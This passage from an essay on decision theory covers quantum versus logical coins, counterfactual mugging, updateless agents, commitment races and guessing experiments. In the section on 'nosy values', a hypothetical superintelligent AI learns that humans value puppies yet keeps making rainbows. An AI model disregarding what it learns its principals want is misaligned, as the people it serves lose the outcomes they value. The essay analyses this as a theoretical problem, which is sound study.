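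Someone who wants only that humanity survives somewhere may have no reason to pay. A commenter pointed out that random quantum events inside the computer will make it get the digit wrong in a tiny share of branches, so some people survive even with the logical trigger. To justify paying, this person would have to say that such small branches don't count, and would then need a stopping point, which they otherwise seem not to have.

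Another commenter compared the choice to one between destroying nine of ten inhabited planets for certain and taking a 90% risk of destroying all ten. Many people would rather be sure of saving one planet, but perhaps partly because its people could eventually resettle the others, whereas survivors in one branch can't resettle another.

One reader was alarmed that people would accept a higher chance of the world ending for the sake of hypothetical people in branches nobody can observe. They argued that two theories with the same predictions should never lead to different decisions. Someone replied that we would care whether a colony ship survived even after it was too far away for us ever to hear from it. The reader answered that we have strong evidence that the ship still exists after it leaves, but no such evidence for branches. Others noted that theories of quantum mechanics don't all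 make the same predictions. Some limit how large an object can be in two states at once, and many-worlds doesn't, so experiments could in principle distinguish between them.

### Harms short of extinction

The preference is much weaker when the harm is smaller. A reader of the original case replaced the end of the world with kicking a puppy and no longer cared which coin the device used. Kicking it in half of the branches seems about as bad as a half chance of kicking it in all of them. The reader also cared less about the coin if the world ended painfully, or if one per cent of the branches would survive anyway. The choice of coin seemed to matter only when all of one's copies might disappear, though the reader later withdrew the comment.

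Less is also at stake with the device than it seems if most branches never contain one. In the discussion of the bombs, several people pointed out that humanity would carry on in those branches whatever happened in ours. The formula above shows how much this matters.

| Case | Quantum trigger | Logical trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Every branch has a device, and nobody survives where it goes off | 0.80 | 0.50 |
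| Every branch has a device, but 1% survive where it goes off | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Only 1% of branches have a device | 0.998 | 0.998 |

In the bottom row, the quantum trigger is better by about three parts in a million. A person's preference can be as strong as the one in the top row only if they believe the device threatens nearly everything that exists. Omega's $100 and $10,000 are far smaller stakes, so most people who prefer the quantum device should be nearly indifferent between the coins when only money is involved.

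### Why the places can't be valued separately

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would object to valuing half of the branches at 0.8. The objection rests on the axiom of independence, a close relative of the separability principle in Allais's puzzle. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A, for any outcomes A, B and C and any *p*. The usual defence of the axiom is the one Samuelson gave for separability, that only one outcome happens.

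Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* points out that this defence fails when *p* measures uncertainty about where one is. A and C then both happen, in different places, and what someone wants in one place may depend on what happens in the other.

Dai illustrates this with a game. A machine copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which. You want at least one of you to get the working vaccine.

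Whichever button you press, you have a 50% chance of being protected. But if you both press A, either both of you are protected or neither is, while if you both press C, exactly one of you is. So you should press C. You can't reach this answer by averaging how good each vaccine would be for the original and for the copy, because vaccine A is worth having in one room only if the person in the other room doesn't get it. If you instead describe the results for both people together, each button has the same result whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the choice.

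Button C is like the quantum device, which is sure to leave survivors, and button A is like the digit. A person can prefer the quantum device without making a mistake about probability.

One commenter thought the problem extended to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade favours, as the paperclip and staple maximisers might. Such trades make events in one world depend on choices in another, but an agent that chooses a whole policy can allow for this and still value each world separately and add up the results. Choosing a whole policy isn't enough in the vaccine game, because the value of what happens in one room depends on what happens in the other.

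### How goods are spread over branches

If Deutsch and Wallace's derivation of the branch weights works, a rational agent must maximise the weighted average, so nobody can rationally value half of the branches at 0.8. The philosopher Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that Deutsch and Wallace have ruled out other preferences by assumption. If many-worlds is true, all the branches exist, so a person can have preferences about the whole set. Wanting to maximise the weighted average is one such preference. Rationality concerns how people act on what they want, so someone who wants the branches arranged differently isn't being irrational.

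Price gives an example of why someone might. A shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach, and a clinic offers to attach a mirror-image copy of his left leg. The operation carries a small risk, which seems reasonable to accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the good leg from the copy and give it to him. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs, and will be given the consent form that "he" signed. Price is much less happy about this than about a small risk to himself, and learning that the other ward is in a branch with very little weight doesn't reassure him.

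Price sees this as a problem about sharing things fairly within a group. Suppose he can leave $1,000 to each of his seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves six children better off and none worse off, yet many people would think it the worse choice because it is unjust. He suggests that a person in many worlds might refuse to let any future self fall below some minimum just to give the others a modest benefit. The same person might happily play lotteries, since most of their future selves would lose only a little and one would be sure to win the jackpot.

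Greaves replied at a conference in 2007 that branching differs from dividing an inheritance because everyone affected is oneself. Price doesn't think this helps. People on their deathbeds make sensible choices about a future they won't see, and decision theory works for them as well as for anyone else. Decision theory depends on what the person choosing wants now, which may or may not include special concern for their own future selves.

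Price's examples make a good case that people may care about how goods are spread over branches, but they don't show that such people should prefer the quantum doomsday device. With the digit, all branches share the same fate, since either all of them survive or none do, while with the photon, half of them are certain to be destroyed for nothing. A person who most dislikes unfairness between branches could reasonably choose the digit.

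If Omega uses a photon to decide the outcome, its offer is much like Price's lottery. One branch loses $100 so that another can gain $10,000. Hardly anyone would call that unjust, though more people would if the losing branch had to give up a leg instead of $100.

### Before and after learning the result

People choose between the doomsday devices before anyone knows what the device will do, but Omega asks for money after the person knows which outcome they got. So preferring the quantum device doesn't settle whether someone should still care about the other outcome once they know their own.

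Suppose you know that the device has spared your world. Omega tells you that, if the device had been about to go off, Omega would have disarmed it on predicting that you would pay a certain sum in a spared world. Three people all value half the branches at 0.8, so they all prefer the quantum device beforehand. Once they know they are safe, they can still value a policy of paying quite differently, even leaving the cost aside.

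| What the person cares about after learning | Value of paying, quantum device | Value of paying, logical device |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own world | 0 | 0 |
| Everything that exists | 0.2 | 0 |
| Every outcome at its original weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With the quantum device, paying raises the share of surviving branches from half to all, which raises the value from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.2. With the digit, the updateless person compares certain survival with a half chance of it, so the policy of paying is worth 0.5. The updateless person would therefore rather face the quantum device but should pay more for a rescue from the logical one, because the more they value half of the branches surviving, the less they gain by saving the other half.

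Price gives a reason for the kind of coin to matter afterwards, based on who exists rather than how goods are spread. Once an ordinary risky operation has gone well, he doesn't worry about the patient he might have been, who lost both legs. He writes, "I have no duty of care to a Man Who Never Was." Beforehand, he gave that patient little weight because he was confident that no such person would exist. On the many-worlds view, such a patient does exist, and giving him a small weight doesn't make his pain less real.

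On this account, the weight a person gives to an outcome under ordinary uncertainty measures their confidence that it is actual, so the weight falls to zero once they learn that it isn't. An updateless agent rejects this account, and neither side can use the doomsday device as an argument against the other.

### Other differences between the coins

The contributor who devised the doomsday case listed several other ways in which quantum and logical coins might differ, without endorsing them all. One concerned Sleeping Beauty, whom researchers wake once on heads and twice on tails. If the coin is quantum, all three wakings exist and only one follows heads, so perhaps she should give heads a probability of 1/3. If a digit of pi decides how often she wakes, only one schedule is logically possible. She was going to wake up whatever the digit was, so perhaps she should stay at 1/2.

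This doesn't change how she should bet money. With either coin, she breaks even if she wins $2 on heads and loses $1 at each waking on tails. The weight of one half represents a share of branches in one case and ignorance in the other, but the calculation is the same.

Another suggestion on the list was that uncertainty about which branch one is in belongs with preferences, as part of a caring measure, while uncertainty about a digit belongs with beliefs. This makes no difference to most choices, because the agent multiplies the two together, but it can matter when someone chooses on another person's behalf.

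Suppose you can get a friend either $100 if a coin lands heads or $120 if it lands tails. You give each result a weight of one half, and the friend gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.4.

- By your weights: $50 for heads, $60 for tails
- By the friend's weights: $60 for heads, $48 for tails

If a digit of pi decides the coin and you know more about that digit than your friend does, you should choose tails, since your friend would want you to use the better information. But if both results occur and the weights measure how much your friend cares about each, choosing tails replaces your friend's values with your own.

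Another entry on the list was that we can settle a logical question just by thinking, but we have to look to find out which branch we are in. The contributor doubted that this was important, because working something out is also a way of observing what happens in one's own head. The contributor also wasn't worried that logical uncertainty would force us to give weight to inconsistent theories, since we could give probabilities only to single statements and treat two statements as equivalent only after proving that they are.

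### Turning one kind of uncertainty into the other

If the difference between chance and ignorance is important, we should be able to tell which one a case involves. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that we often can't. In the commenter's example, a safe contains some ordinary fact about the world, and you can work out the combination by solving a certain mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe feels the same as not knowing the answer to the problem. The commenter thought we could usually convert one kind of uncertainty into another this way and leave our intuitions almost unchanged.

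Another participant answered that we should ask how the fact varies between possible worlds. A sum has the same answer in every world, but the same box can be full in some worlds and empty in others, so opening it tells you only about the worlds where it has those contents. If the combination to a safe is the answer to a mathematical problem, the problem makes the safe hard to open but doesn't affect whether its contents differ between worlds. Someone who cares about what exists can therefore ignore the combination and ask about the contents.

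A random choice can also make a digit of pi behave like a quantum coin. Suppose a quantum device picks one of the first ten decimal digits of pi, which are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Seven of these are odd, so the chosen digit is odd in 70% of the branches. Each digit is a mathematical fact, but the device picks one by chance, and the people in the branches where it picks an even digit exist. Someone who had never seen the digits wouldn't know the 70% figure, so they would be uncertain partly about mathematics and partly about which branch they were in.

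The random choice doesn't affect the outcome if all the digits it can pick have the same parity. In an example from the discussion of the doomsday device, Omega rolls a die, adds 761, and looks up the decimal digit of pi in that position. The 762nd to 767th digits are all 9s, so the result is always odd, but the procedure seems fair to anyone who doesn't know this.

Several logical coins can also give the same spread of results as quantum ones. If ten planets each have a doomsday device and all the devices use the same digit, the planets survive or die together. If each device uses a different remote digit, about half of the planets will probably survive, just as if each had its own quantum coin. A commenter made a similar point about using a fresh digit for each toss. So the preference for the quantum device seems to be a preference against losing everything at once, and the digit is worse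 only because it decides for every branch.

A coin already tossed and hidden under a cup also tests whether chance and ignorance differ. Its result in this branch is as settled as a digit of pi, whether the coin was quantum or deterministic, but only the quantum coin also landed the other way in another branch. While the cup is on, the two coins look the same and one should bet on them the same way, but once it comes off, anyone who cares only about what exists has to treat them differently.

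A logical coin also works only for people who don't know the answer. The original case used the trillionth digit of pi, and a reader objected that this digit was already known to be 2. The reader put the probability that it was odd at about 5%, in case they had misremembered it. Similarly, a coin under a cup works only for people who haven't peeked.

Not knowing feels the same in all these cases, so we can't use that feeling to determine whether the other outcome exists somewhere or is even logically possible.

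### Suspicion of the predictor

People might also treat a digit of pi differently from a quantum coin toss because they don't trust Omega, which could have calculated the digit in advance and chosen its question to get a particular answer. A participant in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* said that a quantum toss "screens off" Omega's influence, meaning that Omega's earlier plans make no difference to the result once the photon has hit the mirror.

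Another reader replied that we could suppose the world's basic program forces Omega to use the millionth digit. The participant then asked where that program came from. If another Omega wrote it, the same suspicion arises. If it is just the laws of physics, the participant was willing to treat the digit like an ordinary coin.

Omega's advance knowledge does not by itself distinguish the two kinds of coin, because Omega can also look at a quantum coin after the toss and before making its offer. It matters only whether Omega chose the bet because of the result.

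How much suspicion would justify refusing depends on the prize. Let *r* be the probability that Omega rigged the question so that it would always ask for $100, and suppose the odds are even otherwise. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *r*) × $4,950 − *r* × $100, which is positive unless *r* is above 98%. With a prize of $101, a fair bet is worth only 50 cents on average, so paying is a mistake if *r* is even half a per cent.

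So someone who judges policies by their original weights, and refuses to pay over a digit with $10,000 at stake, must be extremely suspicious or have some other reason. To find out which, we could let the person choose the digit's position themselves, perhaps by using their phone number. Omega could no longer pick a convenient digit, but the answer would still be a mathematical fact. If the person then became willing to pay, suspicion was probably the reason. (A predictor might foresee which number they would choose and approach only people who were going to lose, so the test would need some care.)

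### Bets on dice before and after the roll

Psychologists have compared bets on future events with bets on past events whose results are hidden. In a 1970 experiment by Rothbart and Snyder, which Heath and Tversky (1991) describe in *Preference and Belief*, people rolled a die and bet on the number either before the roll or after it but before seeing the result. Those who guessed before the roll were more confident and bet significantly more money, although the odds were the same. Rothbart and Snyder attributed this to magical thinking, in which people feel they can influence a die they have yet to throw.

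Brun and Teigen (1990), in *Prediction and postdiction preferences in guessing*, found the same preference in three studies. Asked about guessing a die roll, the sex of a child or the winner of a match, most people wanted to guess before the event, even when someone else was to throw the die. A belief in magical control over the outcome is a poor explanation when someone else throws, and a worse one for the sex of a child. Most people said that guessing beforehand was more exciting and that a wrong guess afterwards would be more uncomfortable.

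Heath and Tversky asked 184 people to choose between two bets on a stock picked at random from the *Wall Street Journal*. They could guess whether it would rise or fall tomorrow, or whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without checking the paper. A correct guess won $5 either way, and a randomly chosen tenth of the participants played for real. Sixty-seven per cent preferred to bet on tomorrow. Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people dislike betting when they feel ignorant compared with what they could know, and only yesterday's price could be looked up.

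Their explanation doesn't imply that people always prefer chance to ignorance. In another of their experiments, 55 students answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and sports and said how confident they were in each answer. They could then bet on the answer or on a lottery whose probability of winning matched their stated confidence. They tended to choose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and their own answer when it was higher. So the students were willing to bet on facts that were already settled when they felt they knew the subject.

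The dice results also depended on whether people actually played. In *Guessing imagined and live chance events* (Robinson, Pendle and colleagues, 2009), 71 younger and 28 older adults imagined throwing a die, and both groups preferred to guess before the throw. With a real die, most of a group of 17 adults preferred to guess afterwards, as did children and 15-year-olds. *Guessing Chance Events* (Rowley, McColgan and colleagues) describes the live version for teenagers, who watched the experimenter throw the die, practised guessing before and after a throw, and then chose which game to play for their last turn. The adult group was small, but the result suggests that people may be poor at predicting how they would feel.

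In a later experiment, the preference depended on who controlled the event. Harris, Rowley and colleagues (2011), in *Agency Affects Adults’, But Not Children’s, Guessing Preferences*, gave 219 adults a game with five pens that looked identical but contained different colours of ink. Either the experimenter or the participant picked a pen and drew a circle behind a screen, and the participant had to guess its colour. Adults preferred to guess after the drawing when the experimenter drew the circle, but before it when they drew the circle themselves. Harris and colleagues think that people who have drawn the circle worry about looking foolish if they name the wrong colour.

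Children of five and six didn't reverse their preference in this way. Harris and colleagues recount an earlier experiment that may help explain why. Children had to put mats under two doors to catch an object that would come through one of them. Before a draw decided which door, 87% put out both mats. When the object was already behind a door but they couldn't see which, only 43% of the five- and six-year-olds did. The others seem to have pictured it behind one door and acted as if they knew it was there.

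In *Uncertainty Revisited*, Guttel and Harel (2008) thought the preference for guessing about the future was robust enough to matter for lawmaking and law enforcement. The results with live dice and pens make it look less stable. People do distinguish chance from ignorance, as Fox and Ülkümen also concluded from their review, but their preference between the two depends on how much they know, whether they are playing or imagining, and who picks the pen. This is a reason for caution about the doomsday device, which we can test only by imagining it.

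None of these experiments presented participants with the mugging, using either kind of coin. The participants were guessing at results they didn't know and could still win, while Omega's victim knows the result and has already lost. The experiments also compared future events with hidden past ones, rather than a quantum coin with a digit of pi. To learn whether people care about the other outcome for its own sake, an experimenter would have to tell them they had lost and then ask for the money. Some participants would need to have lost on the output of a quantum device, and others on a digit of pi whose position they had chosen.

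## How much of what one has learned should be set aside

Someone who pays Omega after losing sets aside only how the coin landed, and still uses everything else they know, including that the coin was fair. So anyone who keeps caring about ruled-out worlds has to say which earlier state of knowledge they use to weight those worlds, and how long to keep using it.

### The same toss every week

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a repeated version of the mugging. After you first pay, Omega comes back every week, forever, and asks for another $100, citing the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in each week when it predicted that you would pay on tails.

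By the prior, every visit is the same bet, worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100.

| Visits so far | Value of paying, by the prior | What you have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,950 | $100 |
| 52 | $257,400 | $5,200 |
| 100 | $495,000 | $10,000 |
| 520 | $2,574,000 | $52,000 |

The sum assumes that you can afford the payments and that each dollar matters as much as the last. Demski also discounts later weeks so that the total over an endless series stays finite. An updateless agent pays every time, for the same reason it pays once. Demski suspects that many people who pay gladly in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth week.

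Someone who gives the heads world a constant weight of only two per cent still pays every week, because the threshold for paying is roughly one per cent. To stop, they must care less as time passes. If their weight starts at one half and halves every year, they stop after about five years and eight months. But before the toss they would have wanted to carry on, because if they stop paying on tails, they also stop receiving the weekly $10,000 on heads.

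For readers who would still pay, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, and Omega cites the same digit every week. The arithmetic doesn't change, so if paying seems more foolish in this version, it must be because an impossible world deserves less concern than one that could have existed. If Omega used a photon instead and many-worlds is true, your hundredth payment would correspond to as much good in the other branch as your first. Someone who would keep paying in the photon case but not in the coin or pi cases probably cares about what exists.

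The growing unease is a weak argument by itself. The bet is the same in the hundredth week as in the first, so if the hundredth payment is a mistake, it is hard to see why the first wasn't. Demski instead concludes from the case that a realistic agent has to be able to learn.

### Ignoring what the predictor ignores

An updateless agent uses evidence, and a variant of the mugging in *Understanding Trust* shows what determines how much evidence it uses. Demski and colleagues imagine a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega lets you watch some practice tosses before the real one. If you lose the real toss, Omega asks you for $10. If you win, it may pay you $100, depending on what it thinks you would have done if you had lost.

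- Suppose Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw. You should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless your probability of losing is above 10/11.
- Suppose Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen. You should then pay whatever you saw, just as if you knew the coin was fair.

The agent has the same prior in both cases, but it learns from the practice tosses only in the first. It ignores exactly the evidence that Omega ignores. In the weekly mugging, the prize on heads always depends on what the agent would do on tails, so the agent never takes the result into account.

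This would be a good answer if the agent had to consider only Omega, but it has to consider every predictor that its prior allows. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives the example of a prior with a 50% chance that you end up in Lizard World, where the lizards admire updating and will reward you greatly if your policy is to update. You know you are on Earth. But if the lizards' reward is worth more than Omega's prize, you will refuse Omega to do better in Lizard World.

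The lizards can make refusing the better choice even at a weight far below 50%. If their reward is worth a billion dollars to you, a weight of one in 100,000 adds $10,000 to the value of refusing, about twice what Omega's bet is worth. An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it will face needs a broad prior, such as the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some weight to any world that a computer program could generate. A prior that broad will include many lizards. Matolcsi gave worlds like this little influence, partly because it is hard to guess what an unknown god would want. That supports giving them little influence if the prior has about as many lizards who punish updating as lizards who reward it, but nothing guarantees such a balance.

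People who say that updateless agents pay in the mugging assume that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, which would make interference temporary. The agent acts on out-of-date beliefs that are continually brought forward, so every fact eventually affects what it does. With a one-year delay, for example, the agent would pay over the same coin for a year and then stop, but it would always pay over a coin tossed last week. It would also stop working for the lizards a year after learning that it was on Earth.

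Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this rule. An imagined critic in the essay objects that an updateless agent gives up something in its own world only when it has a good reason, and that the rule makes it ignore those reasons. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior is only as good as the prior. This is a fair answer about the lizards, which nobody has grounds to believe in. It works less well for Omega's coin, because even someone who has stopped paying can agree that one half was the right probability for heads before the toss.

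Demski also sketches a way to stop paying without forgetting or learning anything, by treating the two worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times and you start with $500. You multiply the amounts you would have at the end in the two worlds instead of adding them.

| Payments | Money on heads | Money on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
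| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This method recommends paying twice and then refusing. It never ruins one world to enrich the other, because the product falls to zero if either world ends up with nothing. But it works only if both worlds get nothing when they fail to agree. If you would keep your $500 without a deal, the tails world can only lose by making one. Demski admits that the heads world has nothing to offer in return, and suggests that the payments might belong to some larger bargain.

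### Nosy values

A prior can also stop an agent from learning what it ought to want. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives the example of a superintelligent AI whose designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows and think the two equally likely. Three seconds after they switch the AI on, it will know which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. A universe full of the wrong one is worth nothing.

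Suppose first that each value applies only in the world where it is correct, so puppies count only in the world where humans value puppies. The obvious policy is then best, with an average of ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95. The AI keeps its original weights but acts as it would have if it had updated.

Demski calls a value nosy if it also applies to worlds where it isn't the correct one, and credits the discovery and the name to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. If humans value puppies and this value is nosy, they also care how many puppies the AI would have made had humans valued rainbows. Suppose both values are nosy and weight the two worlds equally. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 + 100 if rainbows are correct and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100.

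| Policy | Each value cares only about its own world | Both values are nosy |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make whichever humans value | 95 | 95 |

The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies. In the last column, doing what humans want is worth no more than doing the opposite, so the AI's discovery is useless to it.

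With Demski's numbers, the values have to be very nosy for this to happen. If each value counts what happens in the other world at a fraction *n* of what happens in its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + *n*), which is more than 95 only when *n* is above 0.9. But this threshold is the smaller payoff divided by the larger, so if rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, an *n* just over 0.09 would be enough to make the AI ignore what it learned.

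Demski argues that nosy values are hard to rule out, even if they seem too odd to worry about because most people don't want things like facts about puppies in an unreal world. The other world doesn't need to exist, because someone could care about a good stand-in for it. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world and care how it goes. Mathematics also contains a description of each world, or a close approximation, and some people do care about abstract structures. One of Demski's examples is a person who cares what happens in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, even when no computer is running it. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, and so doesn't want to solve the problem by giving such values no weight.

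### Bargaining between the values

Geometric UDT instead uses the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, with the two values as the parties. The fallback is whatever an ordinary updating agent would do. The agent works out how much each value would gain or lose under each policy relative to that fallback, and picks the policy with the highest product of gains. The aim is for neither value to do worse than it would with an AI that simply updated.

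In the nosy example, the fallback is to make whatever humans turn out to value, which scores 100 on the rainbow value and 90 on the puppy value. Always making rainbows would raise the rainbow score to 200 but cut the puppy score to zero, so the rule forbids it. The AI stays with the fallback because every extra rainbow means fewer puppies, which leaves no trade that benefits both values. Both would gain from a swap if puppies were easier to make in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, as in Dai's story of paperclips and staples.

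The agent still behaves like an updateless one, but with different weights. With one half on each value, always making rainbows is the best policy. With 9/19 on rainbows and 10/19 on puppies, that policy only ties with doing what humans want, since both average about 94.7. Demski calls weights like these a "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior that expresses what the designers believe.

A commenter objected that the AI was right to make rainbows all along. If satisfying either value counts the same in every world, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided that "half puppies, half rainbows" is the best description of what people want. But if it describes their uncertainty about what they really want, Demski thought Geometric UDT would be better by their true values, whatever those are.

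That last claim holds if the alternative is an AI that updates, but not if it is one that always makes rainbows, because people whose true value is rainbows would then get 200 instead of 100. Geometric UDT works more like insurance, giving up 5 points on average to avoid a result of zero for people who value puppies. Many people would want that insurance, but the stated values include no aversion to risk, so by those values the commenter is right. Another commenter argued that the mistake came earlier, when the designers told the AI to spread the modelled values over every world instead of doing what the people in front of it want.

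The method also has trouble when one possible value is the exact opposite of another, because nothing can help one without hurting the other. At best both gains are zero, so their product is zero too, and the rule ranks the fallback equal to a change that would benefit everybody else. Demski expects this to be common when a machine-learning system considers a very wide range of values, and suggests that the agent might then need the consent of only a large enough coalition. A reader noticed that two losses multiplied together make a positive number, so the rule also has to exclude policies that are worse for both sides.

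### Committing too early

Martín Soto, who worked on updateless theories with Demski, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that a bad prior is especially dangerous when agents deal with each other. Soto's example is the game of chicken, in which two players do badly if both are aggressive, and each does best by being aggressive while the other gives way. Waiting to see what the other player does, and being aggressive only if they aren't, looks sensible, but an opponent who knows you will do this will be aggressive, because you will give way.

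You could avoid this by committing to be aggressive before learning anything about the other player. Even thinking about what they will probably do can weaken your position, so you are under pressure to commit as early as possible. If both players reason like this, they commit while knowing almost nothing and end up in the conflict both wanted to avoid. This is called a commitment race. In Soto's words, an agent that "just thought for 3 seconds about commitment races" doesn't know what considerations it is missing, and if it freezes its prior at that point, it may never be able to account for them.

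Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use, because the problem recurs in that decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, the other player can exploit that, and if it doesn't, the agent isn't using the information.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent afraid of information. When an updateless agent learns something, it responds the way its past self would have wanted. This stops information from harming it, because new facts can't set it against its past self or its counterparts in other worlds. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless another agent perversely punishes it for knowing something and is itself worse off for doing so.

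Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and admitted to having caricatured them a little. But the prior still determines which observations should affect which actions, and no rule for deciding this is right for every set of beliefs. Two updateless agents that start with different beliefs can each carry out their best plan perfectly and still end up in conflict. Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to avoid such outcomes, but Soto had found no convincing argument that they would. Yudkowsky's point about learning answers the charge that updateless agents have to avoid it, but doesn't help an agent whose past self wanted the wrong response to the news and whose prior doesn't allow for changing its mind.

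### Letting the prior change

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a compromise based on the difference between learning a fact and noticing a possibility. Someone playing a board game may discover halfway through that it has a rule they had never considered. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores such discoveries and sticks to its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of the new possibility. It then follows the plan that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

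Their example is another game of chicken. Alice faces a predictor who moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. A crash costs her 10, swerving when the predictor dares costs her 1, and daring when it swerves costs her nothing. The predictor will swerve if it foresees that she would dare regardless, so she plans to dare whatever it does. Then the predictor dares. Only now does it occur to her that some predictors are "crazy" and always dare. If she should have given this a probability of *p* from the start, her plans are worth:

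- Dare whatever happens: −10 × *p*
- Swerve if the predictor dares: −1

So she should swerve if *p* is above one tenth. If she should have considered crazy and normal predictors equally likely, daring is worth −5 and swerving is clearly better.

Alice doesn't count the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy. If *p* is 0.05, she still dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so this one must be crazy, and she is certain to crash. MacAskill's bomb case raises the same difficulty. An open-minded agent avoids this difficulty only if the new possibility deserved enough weight to begin with.

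One of the three explains in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent can also revise its prior through "philosophy", by reflecting on how it ought to set priors. This might lead the agent to give the lizards less weight, if it concludes that no reasonable principle gives them so much. Neither kind of revision obviously ends the weekly mugging. The coin landing tails is ordinary evidence, and the agent considered that possibility from the beginning. It may not have expected Omega to keep coming back, but this doesn't change the value of each bet.

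Being open-minded also lets others exploit the agent. A normal predictor could dare just to make Alice consider crazy predictors, so that she swerves and loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both prevent this and follow the plan that is best under the wider prior. They would rather follow the best plan.

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, the person who wrote the original post on commitment races objected that agents would now race to do outlandish things to get them into each other's priors. The reply was that Alice would have wanted to swerve if she had thought of crazy predictors from the start, so she is no worse off than someone who knew all the possibilities. The objector answered that the same is true of people who give in to threats. The first reply explains why swerving is best for Alice by her own standards, but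 it still leaves other agents with an incentive to act crazy.

### Is there a principled place to stop?

Open-mindedness is a principled stopping point only if there is an answer to how much weight one should have given a possibility one never thought of. Macé and colleagues leave this open. They discuss a popular proposal called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative weights of the old possibilities fixed but doesn't determine how much weight the new one should get. Some philosophers reject even keeping the old relative weights fixed, since noticing a new possibility can affect how the old ones compare.

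The difference between noticing and learning also has to be clear enough to justify treating them so differently. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can already accommodate possibilities one hadn't thought of. If so, we need a reason why noticing should change an updateless agent's weights when evidence may not. The line is even harder to draw in mathematics, because a person can encounter a statement and its proof together. They would then have to work out what weight the statement deserved without the proof, which requires a logical prior.

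A commenter on Soto's post preferred an agent that uses everything it calculates but remains updateless about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money in muggings based on pi, but the commenter thought these were too rare to matter much. Soto replied that it isn't always clear whether a piece of information is mathematical or empirical, and that other agents might not respect that distinction.

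| Rule | Same coin every week | Same digit of pi every week |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | Always pays | Always pays |
| Update only on calculations | Always pays | Stops once it has calculated the digit |
| Update on everything after a year | Pays for a year | Pays for a year |
| Revise the prior only for new possibilities or philosophical reasons | Pays unless it revises its view of the bet | Pays unless it revises its view of the bet |

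Demski's best argument for letting the prior change is that we don't know exactly what our prior is. Suppose we could build an updateless AI and only had to supply its prior. We would want to give it ours, but we have only narrowed ours down to two candidates, and by the standards of one of them, acting on the other would be a catastrophe. If the AI could find out which is ours, we would want it to do so and use that one rather than act on a mixture of the two forever. Demski thinks we are in the AI's position ourselves, still working out which prior we endorse.

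This is a good reason to keep revising the weights, but not to revise them because of how a coin landed. For that, we would need to know what makes one half the correct weight for a coin after the toss. Demski suggests in a footnote that a toss counts as fair if we can naturally see it as part of a long series that comes up heads about half the time and has no pattern we are clever enough to exploit. By this test, distant digits of pi count as fair for a person with a pencil but not for a computer that can calculate them. The test is also hard to apply to the weekly mugging, because the toss belongs to a series without a pattern, but Omega's visits form a series in which you lose every time.

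### Agents that would keep their own rule

Before the toss, an agent that will stop paying after a year would rather be one that never stops. Demski's imagined critic uses this to argue for never updating at all. In 2024 Demski could answer that nobody had proved that updateless agents would want to keep their own rule either. *Understanding Trust* supplied some such proofs the following year.

In the simplest case, an agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Then for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting, perhaps by having the agent only pretend to use the soldering iron on itself. The two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

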